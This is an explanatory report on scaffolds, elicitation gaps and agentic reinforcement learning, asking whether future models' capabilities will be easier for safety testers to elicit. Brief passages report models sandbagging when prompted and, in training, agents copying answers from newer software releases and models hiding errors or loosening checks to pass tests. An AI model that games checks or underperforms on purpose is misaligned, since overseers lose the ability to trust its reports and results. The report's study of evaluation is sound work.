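# Will Agentic Capabilities Become Easier to Elicit? Scaffolds, Tools and the Testing of Future AI Models

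## What a scaffold does and what makes elicitation hard

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a command or fetch a web page, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the caller sends it again. When a model spends an hour working on a bug in someone's code, ordinary software around it passes on the instructions, runs the commands and records what has happened so far. That software is the *scaffold*, which engineers also call a harness. Model and scaffold together make an *agent*, a system that works towards a goal over many steps and adjusts to what it encounters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness.

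The distinction matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a poor scaffold can make a capable model look harmless. Companies and governments use these tests to decide what safeguards a new model needs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a case in which Glazunov and Brand raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, through changes that included letting the model use tools and reason in writing before answering. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called *elicitation*.

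Developers increasingly train models directly on multi-step tasks with tools, usually by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to the successful ones. One prediction is that models with this *agentic training* will need less scaffolding, making it easier for testers to bring out their full abilities. "Easier" can mean several things, so it helps to look first at what happens in a single run.

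### One run, step by step

Suppose the task is to repair a small program whose tests fail. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a description of the available commands, and the task itself. The model replies with some reasoning and one proposed action, such as a command to list the files in the project. The reply is only text, so the scaffold has to find the command in it, run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage), and collect the output. It then adds the reply and the output to the history and sends the full history back to the model, which can now use the list of files and may propose opening one. This cycle repeats, perhaps twenty times or two hundred, until a reply contains an agreed signal that the work is finished or the run hits a limit. A separate program then checks the repaired code and records a pass or a fail.

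This cycle is the *agent loop*, the simplest scaffold, which the literature often calls ReAct. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes the loop as acting, seeing the result and repeating. The paper contrasts it with Triframe, a somewhat more complicated scaffold that consults an advisor (another model call) before every action.

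The loop takes very little code. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes an open-source coding agent whose core is about 100 lines long. The agent gives the model a single tool, the command-line program bash. It searches the model's reply for a command and runs it, without using the structured format that model providers offer for calling tools.

Even in a program this short, the developer makes many decisions for the model. If a command prints fifty thousand lines, the developer has to decide how many of them the model sees. If the history grows too long for the model to take in, the developer has to decide what to cut. These decisions fall into four groups, and the later sections are mostly about them.

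Tools are the actions a scaffold lets the model take, together with the format of the results the model gets back. A scaffold may offer only a shell, or it may add a browser, a search engine or special commands for editing files.

Memory covers what the model gets to read at each step. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and long runs exceed it. Scaffolds usually handle this with *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the run with a summary. The summary omits details, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones a later step will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that for this reason keeps the complete log outside the context window, where the agent can reread it.

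Planning and control concern the order of the work. In the plain loop, the model chooses the order itself, one action at a time. A more elaborate scaffold might call one model to write a plan, a second to carry it out and a third to look for mistakes, or it might run the same task several times and keep the best attempt.

The budget limits all this. It is usually a *token budget*, the amount of text, counted in word fragments, that the model may read and write before the run ends, but it can also be set in time or money.

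Guo and colleagues divide the same software differently, into six components: observation, context, control loop, action, state, and a layer for verification and governance. In the division used here, observation and action belong under tools, and context and state under memory. Their last layer falls under several headings because it includes tests, checking models, budget control, permissions and safety limits. Permissions and safety limits exist more to constrain an agent than to help it.

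### Scores and the elicitation gap

The score s(M, H, B, T) is the share of tasks in a set T that model M completes in scaffold H with budget B. Announcements of new models tend to give M and T but omit H and B. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration unless the testers explain how they elicited those capabilities.

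Now let s*(M, T) be the highest score that any scaffold and budget within reach would give. The *elicitation gap* of a particular test is the distance between the two:

G = s*(M, T) − s(M, H, B, T)

Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "within reach". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the limit at the effort a motivated bad actor would plausibly make, and includes extra training of the model (fine-tuning) as well as prompts and additional computing power. Strictly speaking, then, the maximum also covers lightly retrained versions of M. Some limit is unavoidable because, according to the same paper, there will always be another way to improve a model's performance on a task. The paper leaves open how much effort is enough. G therefore depends on who might misuse the model as well as on the model itself. The same model in the same test has a larger gap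 if the worry is a well-funded criminal group than if it is a bored student.

The best score may also reflect ability that the scaffold supplied rather than ability the model already had. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that there is no clear way to tell a scaffold that reveals an existing ability from one that lets the model learn it on the spot. In the extreme case, a prompt containing the worked solution would produce a perfect score but no evidence of M's own ability. The distinction may hardly matter for misuse, since an attacker with a good scaffold gets the combined ability either way. It matters more for predictions about plain loops, which lack whatever the scaffold contributed.

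A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so G can never be larger than 1 − s. An agent that already solves 94% of the tasks has a gap of at most six points, however good the untried scaffolds are. Odds give a fairer comparison. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, and going from 94% to 96% multiplies them by slightly more, although the first step is ten points and the second only two. For this reason, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a log-odds scale when they compared scaffolds across several benchmarks. A shrinking gap in percentage points is weak evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering when scores are also approaching 100%.

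### Gap, work and doubt

People who call a model hard to elicit may mean that an ordinary test shows much less than the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has this gap in mind in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The paper reports research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

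They may instead mean that closing the gap takes a lot of work. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that methods carry over poorly from one model or task to another, so a team may have to start again with each new model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two of the models in its study of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability.

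"Hard" can also mean that testers can't tell whether a score has stopped rising because the model can do no better or because they have run out of ideas. METR acknowledges in its elicitation guidelines that testers can't be certain, since another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that brings a large gain within a week. A model may also perform below its ability because someone trained it to fail a particular test, and no amount of scaffold engineering removes that doubt. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, some models could underperform strategically when testers prompted them to, though AISI had seen no evidence that models tried to do so unprompted.

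The gap between a model's plain and best scores, the work needed to close it, and the doubt about whether a better score is possible can move in different directions. In an imaginary example, an older model solves 30% of a task set in a plain agent loop. Its failures are crude, mostly commands in the wrong format, and within a week an engineer writes a scaffold that raises its score to 55%. Three other teams try to improve on that and fail. A newer model solves 80% in the plain loop, and a month of tuning adds only one point. In the fourth month, an outside team reaches 87% by having several copies of the model cooperate. The gap has fallen from 25 points to 7, but closing it took four months instead of a week. Doubt has probably risen too, because such a late improvement makes it more plausible that further work would find another.

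The purpose of the elicitation determines which of the three matters. A company choosing a coding assistant cares about the gap and the work. A tester who wants to conclude that a model *cannot* do something dangerous must care about doubt, because that conclusion rests on the model's failures, and a failure is evidence of inability only if better elicitation would not have turned it into a success.

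### Why agents fail

Testers cannot tell from a success rate alone what the gap consists of. In its March 2024 guidelines for testers, METR sorted agents' failures by how easily further elicitation would remove them.

A *spurious* failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a small scaffold change or a modest amount of training data removes it, and the same fix works on practically any set of tasks. In one of METR's examples, an agent submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of token budget left.

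A *real* failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more effort would help. On a long task, for instance, it may be hard to compress the current state of the work and the lessons from earlier steps enough to fit in the context window.

With a *tradeoff*, the fix is easy for the current task but may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent that checks each step carefully can run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would fix that run but spoil others in which the checking caught a mistake.

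Based on this classification, METR advises testers to fix spurious failures wherever they occur, or to count those runs as successes. A real failure counts as a failure once testers have made an honest attempt to fix it on separate practice tasks and not succeeded. For tradeoffs, METR accepts either treatment, within limits.

METR's category of "real" failures includes those caused by crude tooling, where a better tool exists in principle but would take much labour to build or identify. A "real" failure can therefore still be part of the elicitation gap, but a part that nobody knows how to close without much work. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and said it had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural clusters.

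Still, the scheme is useful for thinking about agentic training. Spurious failures create a large gap that takes little work to close. Tradeoffs require repeated work, because someone has to readjust the agent for each new kind of task. Most of the doubt comes from real failures. Many of the spurious failures on METR's list are bad habits, such as declining to look something up because "a language model" cannot use the internet, doing half the job and suggesting that somebody else finish it, or waiting for a confirmation that will never arrive. A model would lose reward for any of these in training on multi-step tasks, so such training would probably remove them early. Its effect on tradeoffs and real failures is much less obvious.

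### The prediction and its premises

The prediction that agentic abilities will become easier to elicit comes down to three premises:

1. Agentic training teaches the model what the scaffold used to supply, such as planning, recovering from errors and sensible use of tools.
2. What remains of the scaffold is generic. Any agent needs access to a computer, a record of the run and a limit on spending, and much the same software can provide these for every model and task.
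3. So a plain agent loop, given an adequate budget, comes close to the model's best: s(M, loop, B, T) ≈ s*(M, T).

The step to the third premise needs a further assumption. Even if training absorbed everything that earlier scaffolds supplied, a new kind of scaffold could still add something that no training run had covered. The conclusion follows only if such additions will be small or training will catch up with them quickly. Tradeoffs also pose a problem for the second premise. By METR's definition, they may have no fix that works across all tasks, so if they make up much of the remaining gap, the best scaffold for a given test will be a specialised one.

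METR (2024) made an early version of the prediction in a study of how much a model's performance as an agent improves with work done after its initial training. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised agent performance on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's additional work on the agent added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model for agency, it is not easy for others to raise its capability dramatically. But it also expected "substantial headroom to remain", so the study only partly supports the prediction.

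People who build agents have said similar things from experience. The Princeton and Stanford team behind *mini-swe-agent* says it put much emphasis on tools and special interfaces for the agent in 2024, but that a year later, with more capable models, a lot of this was no longer necessary. An Anthropic engineer who built scaffolds for long coding jobs writes that every component encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the window and start afresh from written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this tendency, and *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

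*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, extends the idea to groups of agents. Developers now often assign fixed roles to copies of a model by hand, but Epoch AI expects this to become less common as models learn in training to start and coordinate copies of themselves. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* turns the prediction into a hypothesis for an experiment on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The hypothesis is that the choice of scaffold should affect the performance of the strongest models less than that of mid-range models.

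The third premise resembles an idea in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. The study suggests that, for a fixed model and mix of tasks, success rises steeply with the first few parts of a scaffold (a shell, a tool for reading and writing files, a file of background notes) and then flattens out, after which more engineering mainly improves safety and convenience. It presents this as an intuition that still needs measuring, with the expectation that the point where the curve flattens depends on the difficulty of the tasks. If the prediction is right, agentic training moves that point towards simpler scaffolds.

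Gundlach and colleagues doubt most plainly that powerful future models will do without advanced scaffolds. They consider the possibility, perhaps because such models will design the tools they need as they go, but think it more likely that the importance of scaffolds will "continue — or grow". In their data, scaffolds explain more of the variation in price and performance than models do, but they say the data do not reach far enough back to show a trend, and they offer the forecast as a personal view. In the same post, they argue that scaffolds will concentrate the AI industry in fewer hands. They also expect scaffolds to direct increasingly complicated ensembles of models on longer tasks, and speculate that a company that trains a model inside its own scaffold might improve the two together.

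Guo and colleagues' position is harder to classify. They accept most of the first premise, that behaviour that began in the scaffold moves into the model, at least when it spans only a few steps. But they hold that training only changes how work is divided between the model and the harness, which must still provide access to the environment, stored state and safety controls. These functions seem generic enough to fit the second premise, but the third is at odds with their broader thesis that performance is a property of the model and harness together.

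The Anthropic engineer writes that in some cases the scaffold will matter less over time, and developers can simply wait for the next model to solve their problem. But better models also make it possible to build scaffolds that achieve things the model can't do alone. The engineer is convinced that the space of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves.

Some of this disagreement is about T. Those who expect scaffolds to fade tend to think of a fixed kind of task that once needed elaborate support and now doesn't, while those who expect them to last think of the hardest tasks the newest models can do, which keep getting harder. AISI ran into this difficulty in its trends report. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, the best scaffolds had their largest lead over the plain loop in late 2024, when their success rate was almost 40% higher. The gap later showed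 signs of closing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the latest models.

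## How training on multi-step tasks replaces parts of the scaffold

Developers turn a text predictor into an agent in stages, and each stage replaces a different part of the scaffold's work. Considering the stages separately makes the prediction's first premise easier to judge, because training has clearly replaced some of that work, while the evidence for other parts is mixed.

### From worked examples to tool calls

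Training starts with a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. If asked to repair a program, it may continue with a second request. To get it to act, testers put worked examples in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation is another action in the same format. This sometimes fails. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares base models on SWE-bench repairs with three examples in the prompt. One DeepSeek base model scored 24.8% and a later one 9.4%, but the report notes that the later model did not follow the format of the examples, so its lower score does not show that it knew less about programming.

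The next stage is *instruction tuning*, in which the developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. A plain description of the task can then replace the worked examples. Xiaomi used millions of such pairs, some of them for agent tasks.

Developers also train models to write tool calls in a fixed format, giving the tool's name and arguments in a form that a program can read directly, so that the scaffold does not have to search each reply for a command. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this history, describes how such calls began as single exchanges and how ReAct prompts later strung them into loops. It calls the agents of that period pipelines, because the model supplied the individual moves while hand-written logic or prompts supplied the procedure. In the survey's notation, the old agent's action is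 a = f(π_θ), where π_θ is the model and f is the pipeline around it, while the new agent is the model itself, π_agent ≡ π_θ. This is an idealisation, because some of f always remains, and even a hundred-line loop cuts off long outputs and ends the run at some limit.

The next step was to teach the model the procedure itself. A model can learn this by imitating records of successful runs, but Sang and colleagues point out that complete records of realistic tasks, such as researching and writing a report, are very expensive and often infeasible for people to produce.

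### METR's 2024 experiment

The METR study that offered an early version of the prediction also measured these early stages. It used 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, small web services, two easy hacking exercises and questions that needed web research. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its own agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

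METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. "Basic" had a short prompt and two tools, bash and Python, and read the model's actions from plain text. "Chat" switched to OpenAI's message format and structured tool calls. "All tools" added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. The fourth also generated eight candidate actions at each step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR made this reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the acting model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

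With a demonstration in its prompt, GPT-4's base model solved 5% (±2) of the tasks in the basic scaffold. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6) in the same scaffold. METR's other scaffolds raised that version's score to 38% (±6), a gain that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training multiplied the odds of success by about eight, and METR's scaffolds multiplied them by about 1.4. Two well-known open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

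METR said these figures might be too high, partly because it had picked tasks on which it expected these particular agents to perform differently. It kept some task families only because an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. It had also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the 5% may understate what that model could do.

METR's results may also understate the gains from elicitation. OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed METR only supervised training on examples, and METR left out several obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. METR had also developed its scaffolds mostly for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. That may have exaggerated the gap between the two models, making the gains from elicitation look small when METR compared them with it. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities,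 where more easy improvements might remain.

METR also never ran its more elaborate scaffolds on the base model, so nobody knows whether they would have added forty points there or none. The study shows that training contributed more than scaffolding did, but the prediction is that training made scaffolding *less useful*. Testing that requires varying both training and scaffolding.

### Rewarding whole runs

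The GPT-4 versions in METR's study date from 2023. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) places the start of reinforcement learning on long interactive tasks in 2024, so METR's figures provide little evidence about this stage of training, on which the prediction mostly depends.

In that stage the developer no longer needs a record of how to do the task. A program that can check the result is enough. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, write the objective as

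J(θ) = E[ r(x, τ) ], with x drawn from D and τ from H(π_θ)

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, x for a task from the training pool D, and τ for a complete run that the model produces inside scaffold H. The reward r is 1 if the checking program accepts the final result and 0 if it does not, so J is the model's expected success rate. J is the score s(M, H, B, T) with training tasks in place of test tasks, so agentic training raises the same quantity that an evaluation measures. Because this training takes place inside a particular H, how well a model fits its maker's own scaffold is a separate question.

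The reward arrives once, at the end, and the run behind it is long. Zhang cites one software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Most developers get from the one number to the many actions by comparing runs. The model attempts the same task G times, and attempt i receives an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts a little more probable and everything it wrote in the failed ones a little less probable. It skips text returned by tools, because the model did not write it.

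The standard method assigns credit crudely, because every token in a run gets the same advantage. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the run fail, the dozens of sensible actions after it are penalized as much as the call itself. The method still works because these errors average out over many thousands of runs. If rerunning the tests after an edit helps, that action appears more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so the updates that make it more likely outweigh those that make it less likely. For an action that makes no difference, the updates roughly cancel.

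When all attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that, with eight attempts and a 10% chance of success on each, all attempts have the same result in 43% of groups, which therefore carry no signal. At a 5% chance of success, the share is 66%. They reduce the problem by rewarding the fraction of requested checks that a run passes, and by giving zero to any run that breaks something that worked before. But the method still can't learn from a failure that occurs in every attempt and earns no partial credit, which is a reason to doubt that such training will eliminate the failures METR called "real".

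Developers also add training signals for single steps. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a tool call in the wrong format ends the run with a negative reward. Runs that end normally earn 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Xiaomi's later report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes a gentler version, in which the tokens of a malformed call get no credit if the run succeeds and extra blame if it fails.

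### The habits that training teaches

Correct formatting is the easiest habit to teach a model, because a program can detect each violation. Once a model has learned it, the scaffold no longer needs the tolerant parsers and reminders that older agents relied on.

Training seems to improve tool choice more slowly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines models that could crop and enlarge part of an image before answering. As training went on, using the tool spoiled fewer answers that the models would otherwise have got right, but the models hardly improved at using it to correct wrong answers. Two of the researchers read 100 of the persistent failures in which the models had not used the tool, and judged that they should have used it in 82.

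That result is also relevant to recovery from errors, on which the evidence is mixed. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation when tools don't work as expected. In tests where a tool's response redirected the agent, models trained by reinforcement learning scored above 0.86 on a measure of how actively an agent explores after a failure, while those trained by imitation fell to nearly zero. This is likely because recordings of successful runs contain few failures, whereas a model that learns from its own attempts encounters many. But a model can do better than imitation and still recover poorly, and the image study suggests that avoiding errors is easier to learn than repairing them.

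Training an agent to judge when to stop can make its runs longer or shorter. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a web-search agent at first answered from the first search result. Its success rate rose from about 0.22 to 0.52 as its runs grew from under 3,000 tokens to around 40,000. The bug-fixing agent in the same paper also learned to investigate more before editing, and its success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.43. Mehta and colleagues saw runs get shorter in a model that was already thorough. Its median run on DeepSWE, a benchmark of sizeable new software features, fell from 150 steps to 98 while its score rose.

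They also compared runs by the same model before and after training. Before training, the median failed run on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the target tests. In the pairs they read, the untrained model had dropped a requirement, tested only the cases its own code handled, broken something that used to work, or relied on an assumption it never checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes, most of which would count as spurious in METR's scheme. But the pairs all came from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so they cannot show how often it still makes these mistakes on other tasks.

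Tradeoffs, however, remain after training. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a penalty on successful runs that are much longer than other successful runs at the same task. The penalty applies only when enough attempts succeed, and it trains the model to balance thoroughness against length in a way that suits the training tasks. A tester with harder tasks or a larger budget may have to undo that balance.

### Agentic training at scale

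Xiaomi's two reports are unusually open about how much of this a developer now does. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi assembled about 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general ones. The coding scaffold offered a minimal prompt and three tools (a shell, a text editor and a command to finish). The developers deliberately left out any set workflow so that the model could "discover best practices during training". This design choice applies the first premise. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the specialist model produced by reinforcement learning scored 74.2%, compared with 67.8% for the general model before it learned from such specialists.

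By October 2026 Xiaomi was training MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model of about a trillion parameters, on 1,568 tasks per step. It made 16 attempts at each task, for a total of about 25,000 runs per step, averaging well over 100,000 tokens each. This stage cost $2.6 million, and the model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. Xiaomi had already introduced agentic material before any reinforcement learning, by continuing the model's basic training on a mixture built around recorded agent runs.

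Training reinforces any behavior that earns a reward, including behavior nobody wanted. In repair tasks, some of Xiaomi's agents downloaded a newer release of the software they were supposed to fix and copied the answer. The company repeatedly searched its training environments for such leaks and kept confirmed cases below 2% of runs. In a separate comparison, models trained only on test results, with no grading of quality, increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to get their code to pass.

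Both reports show large gains in simple scaffolds. But training may have raised the best reachable score just as much, in which case the elicitation gap has not shrunk.

### Are a few examples enough?

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) claims, roughly, that agency is mostly a matter of habits that a handful of good demonstrations can teach. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks, repeating each task until it succeeded. The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on the recordings. Its score on AgencyBench, a benchmark of similar work, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model reached only 47.8% after training on 10,000 examples from another dataset. The team concludes from this that careful selection matters more than quantity.

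The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. AgencyBench lists only ten tasks, and one of them is to build a game of Gomoku. The paper's sample request, which it prints to show how much a single demonstration can teach, is to build the same game in stages, from a basic board to a strong computer opponent. If that request was among the 78 used for training, part of the gain comes from practising a task that is also in the test.

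The fine-tuning has little effect on other benchmarks. It raised the average score on the seven outside benchmarks from 42.1 to 45.6. The paper reports a larger rise, from 43.0 to 57.2, because its average includes AgencyBench. When the team removed the command-line scaffold, in which they had also recorded the demonstrations, the averages were 48.7 before the fine-tuning and 50.0 after. Both models therefore did better on these benchmarks without the scaffold.

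The results fit better with a more modest reading, in which GLM-4.5 could already do much of the work and the 78 examples taught it the conventions of one scaffold and one style of task. That would still matter for safety testing, because a motivated attacker might do light retraining. A jump of 28 points would mean that the model had a large elicitation gap on those tasks *after* its developer had finished with it. The 10,000 other examples hardly helped, and a third dataset of 260 examples lowered the score to 29.2%, so the gap is easy to close only for someone with the right demonstrations.

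### Skills that nobody trained

Developers choose training tasks mostly for commercial reasons, so training may leave almost no gap on the work that customers pay for and a wide one on the abilities that worry safety testers. METR hinted at this objection in 2024. In Xiaomi's 2026 run, 68% of the tasks were coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following long contexts. The list includes cybersecurity but has no separate category for other abilities of concern, such as planning laboratory work.

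The reply is that dangerous tasks consist largely of ordinary steps. An agent reads documentation, runs commands and checks results whatever the goal, so habits from software work might carry over. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, though only on closely related coding tasks, in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They took seven public models that other teams had trained on agent runs in the style of SWE-bench. They gave these models three new kinds of task from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified: writing a missing method, completing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and used no scaffold in any of the tests.

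The training had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the other tasks, the trained models did worse than their untrained versions in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10. Many of the differences are small and come from single attempts, so it is safer to conclude that the training didn't improve performance on these tasks than that it reduced it. Formatting errors caused some of the lower scores. One small model fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on writing methods, mostly because it wrapped its code in agent markup or indented it wrongly. But across the three Django tasks, slightly more than half of the new errors were real mistakes in the code.

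Shibaev and colleagues also ran the experiment that METR's design lacked, varying training and scaffold together. The scaffold was SWE-agent, and the task was to write the missing methods:

| Model | In SWE-agent, 10 steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| Same model, trained on SWE-agent runs | 24.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untrained | 8.6% | 64.1% |
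| Same model, trained on SWE-agent runs | 39.6% | 66.6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, since the agents had to open the file themselves while the other runs had its contents in the prompt. The ten-step limit was also tight, and with 75 steps the larger trained model reached 63.5%. Even so, training clearly helped the larger model more inside the scaffold, where it added 31 points, than outside it, where it added 2.5. The model had learned to operate an agent's tools, but its understanding of the code had barely changed. This supports a narrow form of the first premise, because the training taught the model one way of working.

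Broader training seems to transfer more widely. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which supplies training data, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including two that they ran in scaffolds not used in training. Some of these tests are very small (the 20-point gain is a rise from one task to five out of 20) and the company has an interest in the result, but the pooled improvement is statistically significant.

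The two studies are easy to reconcile. Kimi is a far larger model, and all six of its tests were agent tasks at a command line, whereas the Django tests measured whether an agent's training improves coding *without* an agent. The training method may matter too, though the evidence for this comes from only one model. Of the seven public models, only DeepSWE-Preview improved on more tasks than it got worse on, and Mehta and colleagues report that it was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

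Safety testers need to know whether training on software work carries over to quite different agent tasks, and there is little evidence on this. In the closest result, an earlier one from the same company, training a model on long office tasks that included no software engineering raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Some of the training carried over, but office tasks and coding are both routine computer work. Testers who find that a plain loop is enough for coding therefore still know little about whether it is enough for biology.

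## Tools: from special commands to a plain shell

Coding is where testers know most about whether a plain loop is enough, and tools are the part of a coding scaffold that has changed most. In 2024, a model solved 64% more tasks with a carefully designed set of commands than with a bare shell. By September 2026, ten models had solved more than 90% of a related set of tasks with only the shell. This is the strongest evidence for the prediction, although much of it comes from a benchmark with known faults.

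### What SWE-agent's commands did

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that models struggled with the ordinary Linux shell. To change a few lines in the middle of a file, a model had to rewrite the whole file or write a complicated search-and-replace command, and neither method showed it the result. A careless search could print pages of irrelevant lines, which took up space in the context window.

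SWE-agent added simpler commands on top of the shell. Its search commands listed matches in brief form, and if there were more than 50 they listed none and suggested a narrower query. A file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the new version. Before accepting an edit, the scaffold ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors. If the edit had broken the syntax, the scaffold discarded it, showed the model the error and asked it to try again.

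On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with these commands and 11.0% with only the shell. Yang and colleagues also mention a gain of 10.7 points, but that figure matches a comparison with a shell-only agent that had no worked example in its prompt. They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
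| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |

Without the edit command, the agent did no better than the shell-only one, so most of the benefit depended on editing. The one-by-one search, which copied the way people search in a text editor, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to step through every match, sometimes until it had used up its budget or its context window. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since a difference of three points is only nine tasks.

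The linter helped because one failed edit made later success less likely. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. About half of the runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit, so a simple check could prevent many errors. These failures were mostly spurious in METR's terms.

The commands could not prevent every failure. Yang and colleagues used a model to sort the unsuccessful runs on SWE-bench Lite, and it attributed 23% to a cascade of failed edits and 52% to a fix that was wrong or too narrow. Better tools might prevent many of the failures in the first group, but most of those in the second needed a model that understood the code better.

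### A hundred lines and a shell

*mini-swe-agent*, the hundred-line loop from the same research group, drops all these commands. The SWE-bench team uses it to compare models on SWE-bench Verified, the checked set of 500 tasks. They give every model the same configuration and say they don't tune it for higher scores, so score increases from one model to the next should mostly reflect the models.

The increase has been very large. In the results Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks in this scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 64.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 76.8%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, continues the series with 82.0% for Opus 4.7, 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 97.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's models went from 69.0% with GPT-5 to 96.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold also changed a little, because version 1 looked for commands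 in the model's text and version 2 uses structured tool calls. The SWE-bench team warns that scores from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable, but the change of format is unlikely to explain Claude's 44-point rise.

SWE-agent's designers built checks and limits into its commands. In the recent agent runs described in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026), the models write similar ones themselves as the task requires. In one example, the model has to rename a variable across four files. It writes a short Python script that counts the occurrences in each file and stops before changing anything if a count is wrong. Otherwise the script makes all the changes, and the model's command then runs a linter and the relevant tests. In another example, the logs are too big to read, so the model writes a program that loads them into a database and prints a five-line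 summary.

Schmid, who rebuilds an agent scaffold from scratch every few months, had recently argued for separate file tools because careless shell commands could fill the context window or corrupt an edit. Schmid then compared the two designs on the same coding tasks and found that the shell did as well or better. The article gives no scores, so this is more a practitioner's report than a measurement, but the result is consistent with the leaderboard.

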